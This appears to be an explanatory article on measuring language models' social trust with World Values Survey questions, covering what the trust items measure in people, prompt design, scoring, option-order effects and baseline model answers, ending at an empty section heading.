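# Testing language models' social trust with World Values Survey questions, and measuring whether their answers respond to changed facts

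## The World Values Survey trust questions and what they measure in people

The World Values Survey (WVS) is a cross-national survey of values and attitudes that social scientists have run in waves since 1981. One of its best-known questions is about generalized trust, the expectation that people in general, including strangers, are trustworthy. Researchers now ask language models the same question and compare their answers with those of human populations. Some also change a fact that bears on the answer, such as how often strangers return lost wallets, and measure whether the model's answer changes. Interpreting the result requires knowing what the question measures in people, which sociologists and economists have debated for decades.

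The World Values Survey Association, a non-profit with its legal seat in Sweden, coordinates the survey, which covers almost 120 societies according to its website. Seven waves are complete, and the eighth began in January 2024 with fieldwork planned through 2026, according to the Institute for Social Research's *World Values Survey (WVS)* page. Most work on language models uses wave 7, which ran from 2017 to 2022. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) uses it partly because it covers 66 countries and regions, with more than 1,000 respondents in each and a questionnaire in over 50 languages.

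In each country, a local field organisation surveys a sample of adults, though not always by the same method. According to a World Values Survey brochure, all interviews are face to face, with random probability samples where possible. But in New Zealand, the wave 7 team posted questionnaires to people on the electoral roll, according to the World Values Survey sample design for that country.

The World Values Survey master questionnaire for wave 7 requires interviewers to read every question exactly as written and in the printed order, without rephrasing or clarifying it, and to explain to respondents that there are no right or wrong answers. Interviewers never read out "don't know" as an option. They record −1 if a respondent volunteers it and −2 for a refusal or no answer.

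### The trust items and their codes

The central item, question 57 (Q57), asks whether, in general, the respondent thinks that "most people can be trusted" or that one needs "to be very careful in dealing with people". The next six items share the introduction "I'd like to ask you how much you trust people from various groups."

| Item | Whom it concerns | Response codes |
|---|---|---|
| Q57 | Most people | 1 = Most people can be trusted; 2 = Need to be very careful |
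| Q58 | Your family | From 1 (complete trust) through 2 (some trust) and 3 (not very much) to 4 (none at all) |
| Q59 | Your neighborhood | As Q58 |
| Q60 | People you know personally | As Q58 |
| Q61 | People you meet for the first time | As Q58 |
| Q62 | People of another religion | As Q58 |
| Q63 | People of another nationality | As Q58 |

On all seven items a lower code means more trust, so a score that rises with trust requires reversing the codes. Q58 to Q60 measure what sociologists call particularized trust, which is trust in family, friends and neighbours. Q61 to Q63 concern people the respondent may not know, so they come closer to measuring generalized trust.

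Question order also matters. Interviewers ask Q57 after 56 other questions, and shortly before it they ask how often respondents have gone without food or felt unsafe from crime at home. Giving a model Q57 on its own, often in adapted wording, does not reproduce the conditions under which people answered it.

Q64 to Q89 look similar but measure trust in institutions rather than people. Respondents say how much "confidence" they have in each of 26 organisations, from churches and the armed forces to the World Trade Organization. Newton and Zmerli, in *Three forms of trust and their association*, distinguish political trust from both particular and general social trust. Trust in institutions and trust in people can also change differently over time. A paper summarised in the World Values Survey's *Trust in a Changing World* (2026) reports that institutional trust has fallen sharply worldwide,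 while trust between people has followed a mixed course. Averaging a model's answers across Q57 to Q89 would hide the difference between these two kinds of trust.

People's answers to Q57 vary widely by country. Over 60% of respondents in the Nordic countries say that most people can be trusted, compared with around 26% in France and Italy and as few as 5% in Colombia and Peru, according to Our World in Data (2024). The International Household Survey Network (IHSN) publishes raw counts for each national file. In IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024) record for the United States, 1,028 of 2,596 respondents said that most people can be trusted. The table compares that file with four others. The counts are unweighted, so published national estimates may differ a little.

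| Country and fieldwork | Respondents | Most people can be trusted | Need to be very careful | Don't know or no answer | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2017 | 2,596 | 39.6% | 60.1% | 0.3% | IHSN |
| Singapore, 2019–2020 | 2,012 | 33.7% | 65.6% | 0.7% | IHSN |
| Iraq, 2018 | 1,200 | 11.0% | 86.8% | 2.2% | IHSN |
| Cyprus, 2019 | 1,000 | 7.7% | 88.3% | 4.0% | IHSN |
| Egypt, 2018 | 1,200 | 7.3% | 92.4% | 0.3% | IHSN |

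Hardly anyone declines to choose, even though the two options make an awkward pair.

### What respondents take the question to mean

The question is awkward because a person can consistently agree with both options. One concerns what other people are like, and the other concerns how to behave towards them. Suppose someone believes that nine people in ten are honest. If she gains 1 from dealing with an honest person and loses 10 from dealing with a dishonest one, her expected result from trusting blindly is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1. It makes sense for her to be careful, even though she thinks most people are trustworthy. A "2" on Q57 may therefore reflect a low opinion of others, high stakes, or prudence.

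"Most people" is also vague, because respondents differ in how wide a circle they imagine. *How General Is Trust in "Most People"?* (Delhey, Newton and Welzel, 2011) calls this the radius problem and estimates the radius for 51 countries by relating answers on the standard question to answers on a battery about trust in in-groups and out-groups. In 41 of the 51, "most people" mainly meant out-groups, which supports the usual interpretation. But the circle was substantially narrower in Confucian countries and wider in rich ones, and adjusting for it changed some countries' rankings dramatically. A high figure such as the 56% for China in Ipsos' online poll, *30% of adults say most people can be trusted*, may therefore partly reflect trust in a smaller circle.

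Other researchers have asked respondents whom they had in mind. Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Assessing the validity of generalized trust questions*, did so immediately after the trust question. For the "most people" wording, 42% of the answers concerned people the respondent knew, and 22% concerned people they didn't know. Landesvatter and Bauer (2024), in *How Valid Are Trust Survey Measures?*, did the same online with 1,500 Americans and three wordings. They found that 31% of respondents thought of people they knew when the question was about "most people", 30% when it was about people met for the first time (as in Q61), and only 13% when it was about "a total stranger".

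The British and American figures are closer than they look, or at least less comparable. Landesvatter and Bauer grouped answers that mentioned neither known nor unknown people, such as "just people as a whole", with answers about unknown people. They also hand-coded only some of the answers and used a text classifier for the rest. In checks, the classifier missed about three in ten answers about known people, so the true American share may be somewhat higher than 31%.

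Landesvatter and Bauer found that respondents who thought of someone they knew scored 0.064 higher on the "most people" question than other respondents, on a trust scale from 0 to 1. This difference is modest compared with the gaps between countries, but it is large enough to matter when looking for small shifts. It also means that Q61, despite its more explicit wording, does not solve the problem in people.

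### Survey answers and the trust game

Economists have approached validity from another side, by checking whether people who say they trust others also risk money on them. The usual test is the investment game, or trust game, which Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe introduced in 1995. Two anonymous players each receive $10. The first, the sender, passes any amount *s* between $0 and $10 to the second, the recipient, and the experimenter triples it on the way. The recipient then returns any amount *r* of the tripled money. The payoffs are:

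- sender: 10 − *s* + *r*
- recipient: 10 + 3*s* − *r*

If the sender passes $5, the recipient gets $15. The sender then finishes with $12.50 and the recipient with $17.50 if the recipient returns $7.50, or with $5 and $25 if she returns nothing. A recipient who cares only about money keeps everything, and a sender who foresees this sends nothing. These choices are the game's only subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that neither player could gain by choosing otherwise at any stage.

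In the original experiment, however, 30 of 32 senders passed some money, and the average was $5.16, according to EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*. Of the 28 recipients whose partners had sent more than $1, 12 returned a dollar or nothing, and another 12 returned more than their partner had sent. Senders lost about 50 cents on average.

*Measuring Trust* (Glaeser, Laibson and colleagues, 2000) used a variant of the trust game to test the standard survey question. The question followed the wording of the American General Social Survey, in which the second option is that "you can't be too careful in dealing with people". The study surveyed 258 Harvard undergraduates, and 196 of them played the game some weeks later. Only the sender started with money ($15), and the experimenters doubled transfers instead of tripling them. The partners also met before the game. Senders who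 had said that most people can be trusted passed 22 cents more than those who had not, a difference that was not statistically significant. The answers better predicted the respondent's own honesty, as an index of three such questions had a correlation of 0.34 with the amount a recipient gave back.

The null result is too weak to support the conclusion many later writers drew from it, that the question measures trustworthiness and not trust. The standard error on the 22 cents was $1.02, so the data are consistent with anything from about $1.80 less to about $2.20 more. Also, 71% of senders passed the full $15, which left little variation for any question to predict. Two items about strangers did predict sending. Students who disagreed that "you can't trust strangers anymore" passed $2.21 more. The survey had a dozen attitude measures, so one or two could easily predict sending by chance,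 as Glaeser and colleagues point out. But these items predicted transfers only between partners who were strangers, as one would expect if they measured something real.

Eighteen years later, Aksoy, Harwell and colleagues (2018) reran the study in *Measuring trust*. Under the Harvard protocol, they again found no significant correlation between survey answers and amounts sent. They did find one when they switched to the original game, in which both players start with money. One plausible reason is that the partner in the Harvard protocol starts with none, so sending money is partly an act of sharing, which answers to a trust question would not be expected to predict.

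The game is itself an imperfect measure of trust, which limits its use as a check on the survey. Karlan (2005), in *Using Experimental Economics to measure Social Capital and Predict Financial Decisions*, followed borrowers from a microfinance organisation after they had played. Those who sent more money in the game later saved less and had more trouble repaying their loans, and Karlan suspects that sending may reflect a willingness to gamble. Answers to the survey questions on trust, fairness and helpfulness, however, predicted real financial decisions. On balance, the survey question gives some information about conduct, but an answer to Q57 and a transfer in a game are not interchangeable, either for people or for the models that now play such games.

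### Forecast or moral stance

These disputes reflect a disagreement about what generalized trust is. On one account, it is a forecast, so a person who says that most people can be trusted is using her experience and other knowledge to estimate how others will behave. The gap between 5% in Peru and over 60% in the Nordic countries could then reflect, at least partly, real differences in how safe it is to rely on strangers.

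The political scientist Eric Uslaner defends the other account in *The Moral Foundations of Trust* (2002). He argues that generalized trust is mainly a moral view about how one ought to treat people, which children learn early from their parents and later experience hardly changes. Landesvatter and Bauer report that when respondents thought aloud about the "most people" question in a pilot for an American election survey in 2000, 58% referred to a general worldview and 23% to personal experiences. This only partly supports Uslaner, because a worldview such as "people are basically decent" is also a loose prediction about how people will behave.

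Trust games give some support both to the view that trust is a moral stance and to the view that it is a prediction of how others will behave. Ashraf and colleagues (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, note that senders often gain nothing by trusting, so people who saw it purely as an investment would keep making bad ones. Part of what they send probably reflects norms or the pleasure of being kind. The Harvard finding that trusting respondents are themselves trustworthy also fits a moral stance, although these respondents may only be predicting others' behaviour from their own.

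Narrower expectations seem to respond to experience. The Harvard students also put a dollar value on having an experimenter go to a public place and drop an envelope that was addressed to them and held $10. Those who had lost something in the mail more recently tended to value the drop less, though the effect was only marginally significant.

Berg's team tried something closer to a changed fact by giving 28 new senders a summary of how the first 32 pairs had played. The summary showed that many recipients had kept everything, but that transfers of $5 and $10 had made money on average. The average transfer barely moved, from $5.16 to $5.36, while those two amounts went from about a third of all choices to half, a shift that the average alone would not show. With so few players the rise was not statistically significant, but a forecaster who had read the summary might well have behaved this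 way.

The two accounts lead to different expectations about how answers will respond to changed facts. Suppose a respondent believes that strangers in her country return five lost wallets in ten, then learns that they return nine. If she treats Q57 as a request for a forecast, she has a reason to move towards "most people can be trusted", unless she thinks wallets are a poor guide to other dealings. If she treats it as a question about how one should approach other people, she can accept the new figure and keep her answer without inconsistency. Similarly, a language model whose answer to Q57 stays the same may have failed to use the fact, or it may be giving the kind of answer on which the fact has no bearing. Q57 alone can't show which is the case, so it helps to add a question that asks directly for a forecast, such as how many of ten lost wallets strangers would return.

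## Putting the questions to a model and scoring the answers

A WVS interviewer reads Q57 aloud and writes down a 1 or a 2. Researchers have no equivalent routine for language models, so they have to decide whose opinion to ask for, how to word the question, what form the answer can take and how to turn it into a number. Of the 25 earlier studies that Libovický (2026) lists in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, some took one answer per question, some took a hundred, and others read the probabilities of the options without generating an answer.

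These choices matter especially when testing whether answers respond to changed facts, because swapping the two options can shift the answers as much as changing the facts does.

### Whose answer to ask for

A researcher can ask for the model's own answer, for the answer of a persona (such as a nurse in Lima), or for a prediction of how people in a given country respond. The researcher can check a prediction against survey data, but it measures the model's knowledge of other people's answers. If a model predicts a trust rate of 5% for Peru, the prediction is accurate and doesn't show that the model itself is distrustful.

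Examples in the prompt may also influence such predictions. Liu and colleagues showed models five worked examples, then had them state the percentage for each answer to a question. One example was Q60, on trust in people one knows personally, with about 66% of the answers in the two distrustful categories. Anyone measuring trust should keep trust questions out of the examples.

Giving a model a persona can also distort its answers. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and had them fill in a 68-item workplace questionnaire. The simulated employees used less of the answer scale than the real ones. The standard deviation within each respondent was 0.79 for simulated employees and 1.19 for real ones. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*,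 asked three recent models to predict how 340 Americans had answered two questions about vaccines, given six facts about each person. In the real survey, 4% disagreed that vaccines are safe. Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted that 34% would disagree, and GPT-5.4-mini predicted that none would. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave almost identical answers across ten runs, so repeatable answers can still be badly wrong.

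A persona can also contain what the researcher wants to measure. For example, the personas in *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) include an answer to Q57, so Q57 can't be used as a test item.

To test whether answers respond to changed facts, it is usually best to ask for the model's own answer, because a model answering as a persona may be right to ignore a fact that the character would not know or believe. It is still useful to ask separately how people in a given country would answer, which tests the model's knowledge of responses there.

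### Wording

Using the official wording keeps the answers comparable with human data, and *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (2026) uses it to put Q57 to simulated respondents. But some WVS questions make little sense for a model. Libovický replaced "your life" with "human life" to reduce refusals. Q57 doesn't need this kind of change because it is about people in general, but Q58 to Q60 are about the respondent's family, neighbourhood and acquaintances, which a model doesn't have.

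Asking a question in only one wording, official or not, can't show how much the answer depends on the phrasing. *The Generation Gap* (2024) found inconsistent answers to 56.3% of WVS questions across eight prompts. For 95.5% of the questions, more than half of the answers fell on one option or the option next to it. That indicates some stability on a ten-point scale, but not on Q57, where the neighbouring option is the opposite answer.

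*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) reached a more favourable conclusion. It used some 8,000 newly written questions on more than 300 topics and found that large models of the time were at least as consistent across paraphrases as the human participants. The models were less consistent on controversial topics such as euthanasia. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) compared three sets of factual questions with three sets of opinion questions, including WVS items. For each question, it calculated the share of prompt variants that produced the most common answer. With paraphrases, this share averaged 0.94 on factual questions and 0.89 on opinion questions. Rewording a question without changing its meaning therefore seems to add some noise, but a fairly modest amount.

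Paraphrasing a question can easily change its meaning. A usable paraphrase of Q57 is "In general, are most people trustworthy, or does one have to be very careful with them?" Asking "Can most people be trusted, yes or no?" changes the meaning because it drops the alternative of being very careful. Even small changes of emphasis can matter. Johnson (2026) illustrates this in *Measuring the Machine* by asking PaLM, a 2022 Google model, how important religion is, how unimportant it is, and both together in either order.

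Another option is to ask the model for advice for a friend who is moving to a new city and wants to know whether to trust most people there or be very careful. This is closer to how people use models, but it elicits a view only on how to behave, not on what other people are like. A model's survey answers may also be a poor predictor of its advice. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that models' ratings of actions in everyday situations correlated only weakly with their survey answers, mostly at 0.2 to 0.4. Advice is best scored separately, not pooled with paraphrases of Q57.

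### Answer format

Most studies require the model to choose one of the listed answers. In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in LLM Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) told models that they "must pick one of the answer options" and should reply only with its label. The models rarely gave a usable label without this instruction, but 96% of replies were valid with it.

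Offering a neutral option can change the result. Mazeika and colleagues used forced choices between saving lives in different countries, and concluded that GPT-4o valued some nationalities above others. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated the comparisons on a four-point scale and on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint. GPT-4o again favoured some countries on the four-point scale, but chose the midpoint every time on the five-point scale. It may still have had a weak leaning that the midpoint hid. A middle option on Q57 could likewise attract all the answers and leave no shift to measure, so the original two-option version is more useful.

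The two-option format also has a drawback. If a model already chooses "very careful" in every sample, we can't tell from its answers whether a discouraging fact made it more cautious. A scale from 0 to 10 leaves more room for movement, but Rupprecht and colleagues found that nearly all models reproduced their answers less well on longer scales. A reasonable compromise is to keep Q57 as the main item and add a scale as a second measure.

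Free-text answers avoid forcing the model to choose an option, but they then have to be coded. Moore and colleagues used Llama 3 to classify the stance of open-ended answers. Language models can make mistakes even when extracting a label from a short reply. When Rupprecht and colleagues tested them on this task against hand-labelled replies, accuracy ranged from 77% to 97.5%, while a carefully written search pattern got every reply right. Search patterns won't work for free text, so researchers should hand-code a sample and report how often the classifier's labels match.

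Researchers must also decide whether the model should reason before it answers. Khan and colleagues had models rate job applicants' cover letters that differed in cultural tone, and asking the models to explain first significantly changed their ratings on three of six cultural dimensions. Libovický recommends having the model write out its reasoning first (chain-of-thought prompting) because this tended to bring answers closer to those of human populations. In the comparison of sampled answers with the American data, it did so for three of the four models, but EuroLLM's average squared difference from the human mean roughly doubled, from 0.059 to 0.125.

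The better argument for reasoning here is that it gives the model a chance to use the fact, since a fact test doesn't aim to match human averages. It makes sense to use reasoning in the main test, run a smaller test with direct answers, and keep the reasoning setting the same whenever the fact changes.

### Reading the answer

There are three common ways to turn a model's output into a share for each option. Shen and colleagues give the formulas:

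- **Option probabilities:** *p*ᵢ = exp(*l*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*l*ⱼ), where *l*ᵢ is the model's raw score for label *i*, such as "A", as the next token (a word or piece of a word).
- **Sequence perplexity:** *p*ᵢ = (1/PPLᵢ) / Σⱼ (1/PPLⱼ), where 1/PPLᵢ is the geometric mean of the probabilities of all tokens in the full answer, such as "A. Most people can be trusted".
- **Repeated sampling:** *p*ᵢ = *n*ᵢ / *N*, where *n*ᵢ counts how often the model chose option *i* in *N* answers.

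Option probabilities are precise and take little compute to obtain, but many commercial providers don't give researchers access to them. They are also misleading if the model would have begun its reply with something other than a label. Many models treat "A" and "A" with a space before it as different tokens, and Shen and colleagues found that reading the probability of one instead of the other could change the preferred answer on more than half of the questions.

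The same study compared the three methods on 206 WVS questions, using ten models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. It varied the prompt style, the order of the options and the labels. All three methods gave unstable results, although larger models did better and sequence perplexity was the most stable method overall.

That stability may come partly from the formula. Suppose a model gives label A a probability of 0.9 and label B a probability of 0.1, and each label is followed by six tokens that the model predicts with near certainty. The geometric means over seven tokens are 0.9^(1/7) = 0.985 and 0.1^(1/7) = 0.720, so the shares become 58% and 42%. If a new fact swapped the two labels' probabilities, the measured shift would be 80 percentage points with option probabilities but only 16 with sequence perplexity. Shen and colleagues point out that a method that always gave every option the same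 share would be perfectly stable and meaningless. Shrinking the noise and the response together does not make a method better at testing whether answers respond to changed facts.

Sampling works with any model and lets it reason, so it is usually the best choice. The temperature, which controls how random the output is, should be 1 because lower values exaggerate the majority answer. On a two-option question, an option with a 10% probability at temperature 1 comes up only about 4% of the time at 0.7, and five samples have an 81% chance of missing it entirely. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, goes further and returns one answer with no indication of how probable the other options were. Libovický found that greedy answers were further from the American averages than sampled ones for all four models, with and without reasoning.

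Libovický also recommends at least 100 samples. That figure comes from a score averaged over 143 questions, where random errors largely cancel out. For a single question with two options, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*), which is 0.05 for 100 samples when *p* is 0.5. A 95% interval then extends about 10 percentage points in either direction, which is too wide to detect small shifts. With 400 samples, it extends about 5 points.

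### Option order, codes and missing answers

The order of the options often affects answers more than the wording of the question. *Questioning the survey responses of LLMs*, an early evaluation of 43 models on the American Community Survey, found that models tended to choose options labelled "A". Rupprecht and colleagues instead found that nine models from 2024, including Gemini 1.5 Pro and several versions of Llama, all favoured the last option. Llama-3.1-8B chose the same answer more than twenty times as often when it came last as when it came first. The researchers wrote eleven variants of each of 62 WVS questions: five changed the answer options, five changed the wording, and one combined a paraphrase with reversed options. They asked each model every version, including the original, 25 times, and collected 167,400 responses in total.

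Khan and colleagues found similar instability in five larger models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of four-point scales, or asked for the full text of an answer instead of its label. These changes often shifted a model's average answer by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

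These figures describe old models and shouldn't be used to predict how a current one will behave, but the problem persists in more recent work. In the study by Kamal and colleagues, shuffling the options reduced average consistency to 0.485 on factual questions and 0.328 on opinion questions. The gap was much smaller when averaged over all types of change, with consistency of 0.849 on factual questions and 0.787 on opinion questions. The study names only model families (Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen), not versions, so it is hard to tell how recent the models were.

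The very low figures for shuffling should also be read with some caution, because the method section describes converting substituted labels back to their original meaning but doesn't describe the same step for shuffled opinion items. If the researchers compared letters, a model that always chose "most people can be trusted" would look inconsistent whenever that option moved from A to B. Storing the text of the chosen option with every answer, and scoring that text instead of the letter, avoids this problem.

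Since the bias can run in either direction, no fixed correction will work for all models. The practical solution is to ask every question equally often in each order and average the results. If the first option is always labeled A, this balances the effects of position and label, although it can't separate them.

The official codes are another source of error because lower codes mean more trust, so a fact that raises trust lowers the average code. On Q58 to Q63, the formula (4 − code)/3 converts the answers to a scale from 0 (no trust at all) to 1 (complete trust). On Q57, "most people can be trusted" scores 1 and "need to be very careful" scores 0, so the average is the share of trusting answers. The items still have different spreads, which matters when combining them. *Trust, Rule of Law, and the Size Premium* (2026), which builds an index from human data, standardises each trust item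 before averaging.

Some replies contain no usable answer. In the study by Rupprecht and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B gave no substantive answer to questions about elections in 91.3% of cases, even with the original wording. Shen and colleagues divide each invalid reply equally among the options, which moves the score towards the middle. If 30% of replies are refusals and all the others choose "very careful", the trust score is 0.15, even though no valid answer expressed trust. It is better to calculate the score from valid answers only and report the non-response rate beside it, separately for each version of the fact, because a refusal can be a reaction to the fact.

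### Whether the answers fit together

A model can match the human average on every question and still combine its answers in ways that people do not. Libovický's self-correlation distance measures this. In the human data, one calculates the correlation between each pair of questions across respondents. For the model, one asks all the questions in a single conversation, repeats the conversation many times, and treats each run as a respondent. The distance between the two correlation matrices is

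*d* = √(Σᵢⱼ (*r*ᵢⱼ(model) − *r*ᵢⱼ(human))²).

For example, suppose the correlation between trust in strangers (Q61) and trust in people of another religion (Q62) is 0.4 among people and 0.9 across a model's runs. The difference of 0.5 appears twice in the matrix, so *d* = √(0.25 + 0.25) ≈ 0.71.

Libovický tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 143 WVS questions. The self-correlation distance ranged from 0.64 to 0.95 between human populations and from 1.17 to 2.13 between models and Americans. Mistral, with reasoning and sampled answers, had the lowest average squared difference from the Americans (0.022), which is about the difference between Western countries. Its self-correlation distance was still 1.62, because its answers followed a more rigid pattern than people's do. The distances must have been rescaled somehow, since the diagonal of an unscaled 143-by-143 correlation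 matrix would by itself contribute about 12 to the matrix's norm. They can be compared with each other, but not with the 0.71 above.

The measure treats runs of one model like survey respondents, which is questionable because runs differ by chance, while respondents differ in background and experience. The model's earlier answers also stay in the conversation, which may make later ones more uniform. If the model gives the same answer to a question in every run, the correlation is undefined. In a trust test, the measure is most useful for showing when Q57 and Q61 to Q63 should not be counted as four independent pieces of evidence because the model is in effect repeating one answer.

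### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. A researcher gives a model Q57 in eight wordings, the official one and seven paraphrases, each with the answer options in both orders. The model answers each version 25 times at a temperature of 1, for a total of 8 × 2 × 25 = 400 answers, all valid. The table shows how many of the 25 answers to each version were "most people can be trusted".

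| Wording | Trusting option first | Trusting option last | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 6 | 14 | 0.40 |
| Paraphrase 1 | 9 | 15 | 0.48 |
| Paraphrase 2 | 4 | 12 | 0.32 |
| Paraphrase 3 | 8 | 16 | 0.48 |
| Paraphrase 4 | 5 | 13 | 0.36 |
| Paraphrase 5 | 10 | 18 | 0.56 |
| Paraphrase 6 | 7 | 13 | 0.40 |
| Paraphrase 7 | 7 | 11 | 0.36 |
| All | 56 of 200 | 112 of 200 | 0.42 |

The trust score is 168/400 = 0.42. Option order has a large effect. The share of trusting answers is 0.28 when the trusting option comes first and 0.56 when it comes last. A researcher who used only one version of the question could have reported a score anywhere from 0.16 to 0.72.

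The noise floor is how much two scores should be expected to differ when no fact has changed. The eight scores in the last column have a standard deviation *s* of 0.08. If the researcher compared this set with another set of eight wordings, the standard error of the difference would be *s* × √(2/8) = 0.04. Doubling that gives a noise floor of 0.08, so a rise from 0.42 to 0.47 could be noise.

One can check this without assuming a particular distribution by splitting the wordings into two groups of four and comparing the groups' averages. The averages differ by 0.10 or less in 33 of the 35 possible splits, and the largest difference is 0.12. Both values are somewhat higher than 0.08 because each group contains only half the wordings.

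A better design uses the same eight wordings, in both orders, with and without the changed fact, so that differences between wordings largely cancel out. The researcher finds this design's noise floor by running the unchanged condition twice. In the example, chance variation in sampling would give a noise floor of about 0.07, and more samples would reduce it.

However, more samples cannot replace more wordings if the trust score is meant to hold beyond the particular phrases used. In *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, Helm and Priebe (2026) split 50 paraphrases of a message about buying sneakers into two groups and asked simulated shoppers to respond. Both groups carried the same message, so a sound test at the 5% level should find a difference about 5% of the time. Under some settings, two standard tests found one in more than 80% of cases, and these false differences became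 more common as the number of samples grew. The tests treated the shoppers as independent, although a paraphrase that appealed to one tended to appeal to others.

Helm and Priebe propose a test that treats each paraphrase as one observation. Applied to a changed fact, it works as follows:

1. For each wording, subtract the trust score without the changed fact from the score with it.
2. Average these differences.
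3. Reverse the signs of the differences in every possible combination, or in a large random selection, and recalculate the average each time.
4. The p-value is the share of these averages that are at least as far from zero as the original one.

With five wordings, there are only 32 combinations of signs, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06, and even a perfectly consistent shift can't reach the 5% level. Reaching it takes at least six wordings, and eight allow a p-value as low as 0.008. For nearly every model, Helm and Priebe detected real differences more often with 20 paraphrases sampled 5 times each than with 5 paraphrases sampled 20 times each, although both designs use 100 samples.

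## How models answer the trust questions when no facts are supplied

A researcher first has to measure a model's answers without supplied facts, as a baseline for judging how far a changed fact moves them. These baselines vary a good deal between models. For example, two models answered the same trust question on behalf of the same 14,000 people, and their results fell on opposite sides of the human average.

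### Trust, fairness and helpfulness

Those people had answered the European Social Survey (ESS), which includes a version of Q57 and two companion questions, each on a scale from 0 to 10. The questions are whether most people can be trusted or you can't be too careful, whether most people would try to take advantage of you or try to be fair, and whether people mostly try to be helpful or look out for themselves.

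Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, turned 500 respondents from each of 28 countries into personas. Each persona listed 31 attributes, including country, age, income and the respondent's own ratings of 21 personal values, but no answers on trust. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 attitude questions as each persona. Since every persona had a human original, the researchers could compare the models with exactly the same people:

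shift = (mean model answer − mean human answer) / standard deviation of the human answers.

| Item | Shift, Gemini | Shift, GPT-5-mini | Share giving the most common answer: people | Gemini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most people can be trusted | −0.56 | +0.49 | 19% | 43% | 33% |
| Most people try to be fair | +0.17 | +1.06 | 20% | 35% | 43% |
| People mostly try to be helpful | +0.51 | +1.02 | 20% | 39% | 47% |

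On the trust item, the two models differed by more than one standard deviation of the human answers. They leaned the same way on 12 of the 15 questions, and trust was one of two on which they clearly disagreed, so we can't say that language models in general are more or less trusting than people. GPT-5-mini also dates from August 2025, and newer models may lean differently, so a published baseline can't replace measuring the model under test.

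Compared with people, both models scored lower on trust than on fairness and helpfulness. Gemini was below the human average on trust and above it on the other two. The wording may explain part of this, because the trust item offers being careful as the alternative, while the other two ask only what people are like. Another possible reason is that models tend towards socially desirable answers, and it is more agreeable to call people fair and helpful. Asking all three items in a fact test would help show whether a fact changed the model's view of other people or only its advice about dealing with them.

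### Answers piled on a few options

The table also shows that about a fifth of the people gave the most common answer to the trust item, compared with a third of GPT-5-mini's personas and over two fifths of Gemini's.

This doesn't mean that all personas answered alike. Suchecki and Florès predicted the answers from the 31 attributes and expressed the result in units of human variance:

explained variance = *R*² × Var(model answers) / Var(human answers),

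where *R*² is the share of the variance in a set of answers that the attributes predict. On the trust item, this was 0.172 for people and 1.213 for Gemini. As *R*² can't exceed 1, Gemini's answers must have varied at least 1.2 times as much as the human ones. Gemini used few points on the scale but placed them far apart, as if it gave one type of persona a 3 and another a 7.

The persona's description therefore determines the model's answer far more than the same traits determine a real person's. For GPT-5-mini, the strongest influences on the trust item were the persona's country (23% of the explained variance) and how much the persona valued understanding different people (16%). On the helpfulness item, the persona's rating of "helping people" accounted for 35% of the explained variance, which suggests that the model was partly matching words in the question to words in the description.

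In a fact test, the changed fact has to shift the answer despite these cues. When the strongest cue was removed, the second strongest became the main influence on 13 of the 15 questions, so the persona still wasn't neutral. Repeating the questions doesn't reproduce the variety of human answers either, since GPT-5-mini's answers varied across runs only 12% as much as people's answers do after accounting for the 31 attributes.

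Some of this uniformity comes from training. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* divides the standard deviation of simulated answers by that of real respondents to the same question in the same country. A ratio of 1 means the simulated answers vary as much as the real ones. The ratio was 1.22 for Llama 3.1 70B before any instruction tuning and 0.59 after the first stage, while accuracy rose by less than one percentage point. Finetuning a later version on WVS answers raised accuracy from 49.7% to 57.9% but lowered the ratio from 0.64 to 0.50. The finetuned model's answers had 70% to 87% of the human spread in five Western countries, but 11% in Nigeria. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changed fewer than 4% of its answers.

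Even a good guesser would show some of this loss, because always giving the most likely answer produces too little variety when a description only partly determines someone's answer. The study estimates that an ideal guesser with the same personas would have a ratio of about 0.31. The ratios for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya were lower still, so good guessing can't fully explain the loss.

The ratio measures differences between people within a country, although the study's subtitle uses the term "cross-cultural variance". It doesn't show that the model's answers for different countries have become more alike. None of the six test questions was about trust in other people, so the result applies to Q57 only by analogy. Still, anyone who finetunes a model on survey answers should measure its baseline again before running a fact test.

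Models also repeat themselves when they answer without a persona. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) asked ten commercial models each of 53 ESS questions 20 times at the default settings. DeepSeek V4 gave the same answer all 20 times on 15% of the questions it answered, GPT-5.5 on 54% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 77%. The questions cover many kinds of opinion, not just trust.

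Even 20 identical answers don't prove that a model always answers the same way. A model with a 14% chance of choosing the other option each time would still give 20 identical answers about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

A lopsided baseline limits what a fact test can detect. If a model answers "need to be very careful" 97% of the time, a discouraging fact can lower the trusting share by at most 3 percentage points, which is less than the noise floor in the worked example above. An encouraging fact could raise it by up to 97 points. Researchers can run a pilot without facts to see in which direction the answers can shift more, then choose facts that should shift them that way.

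### What a country name contributes

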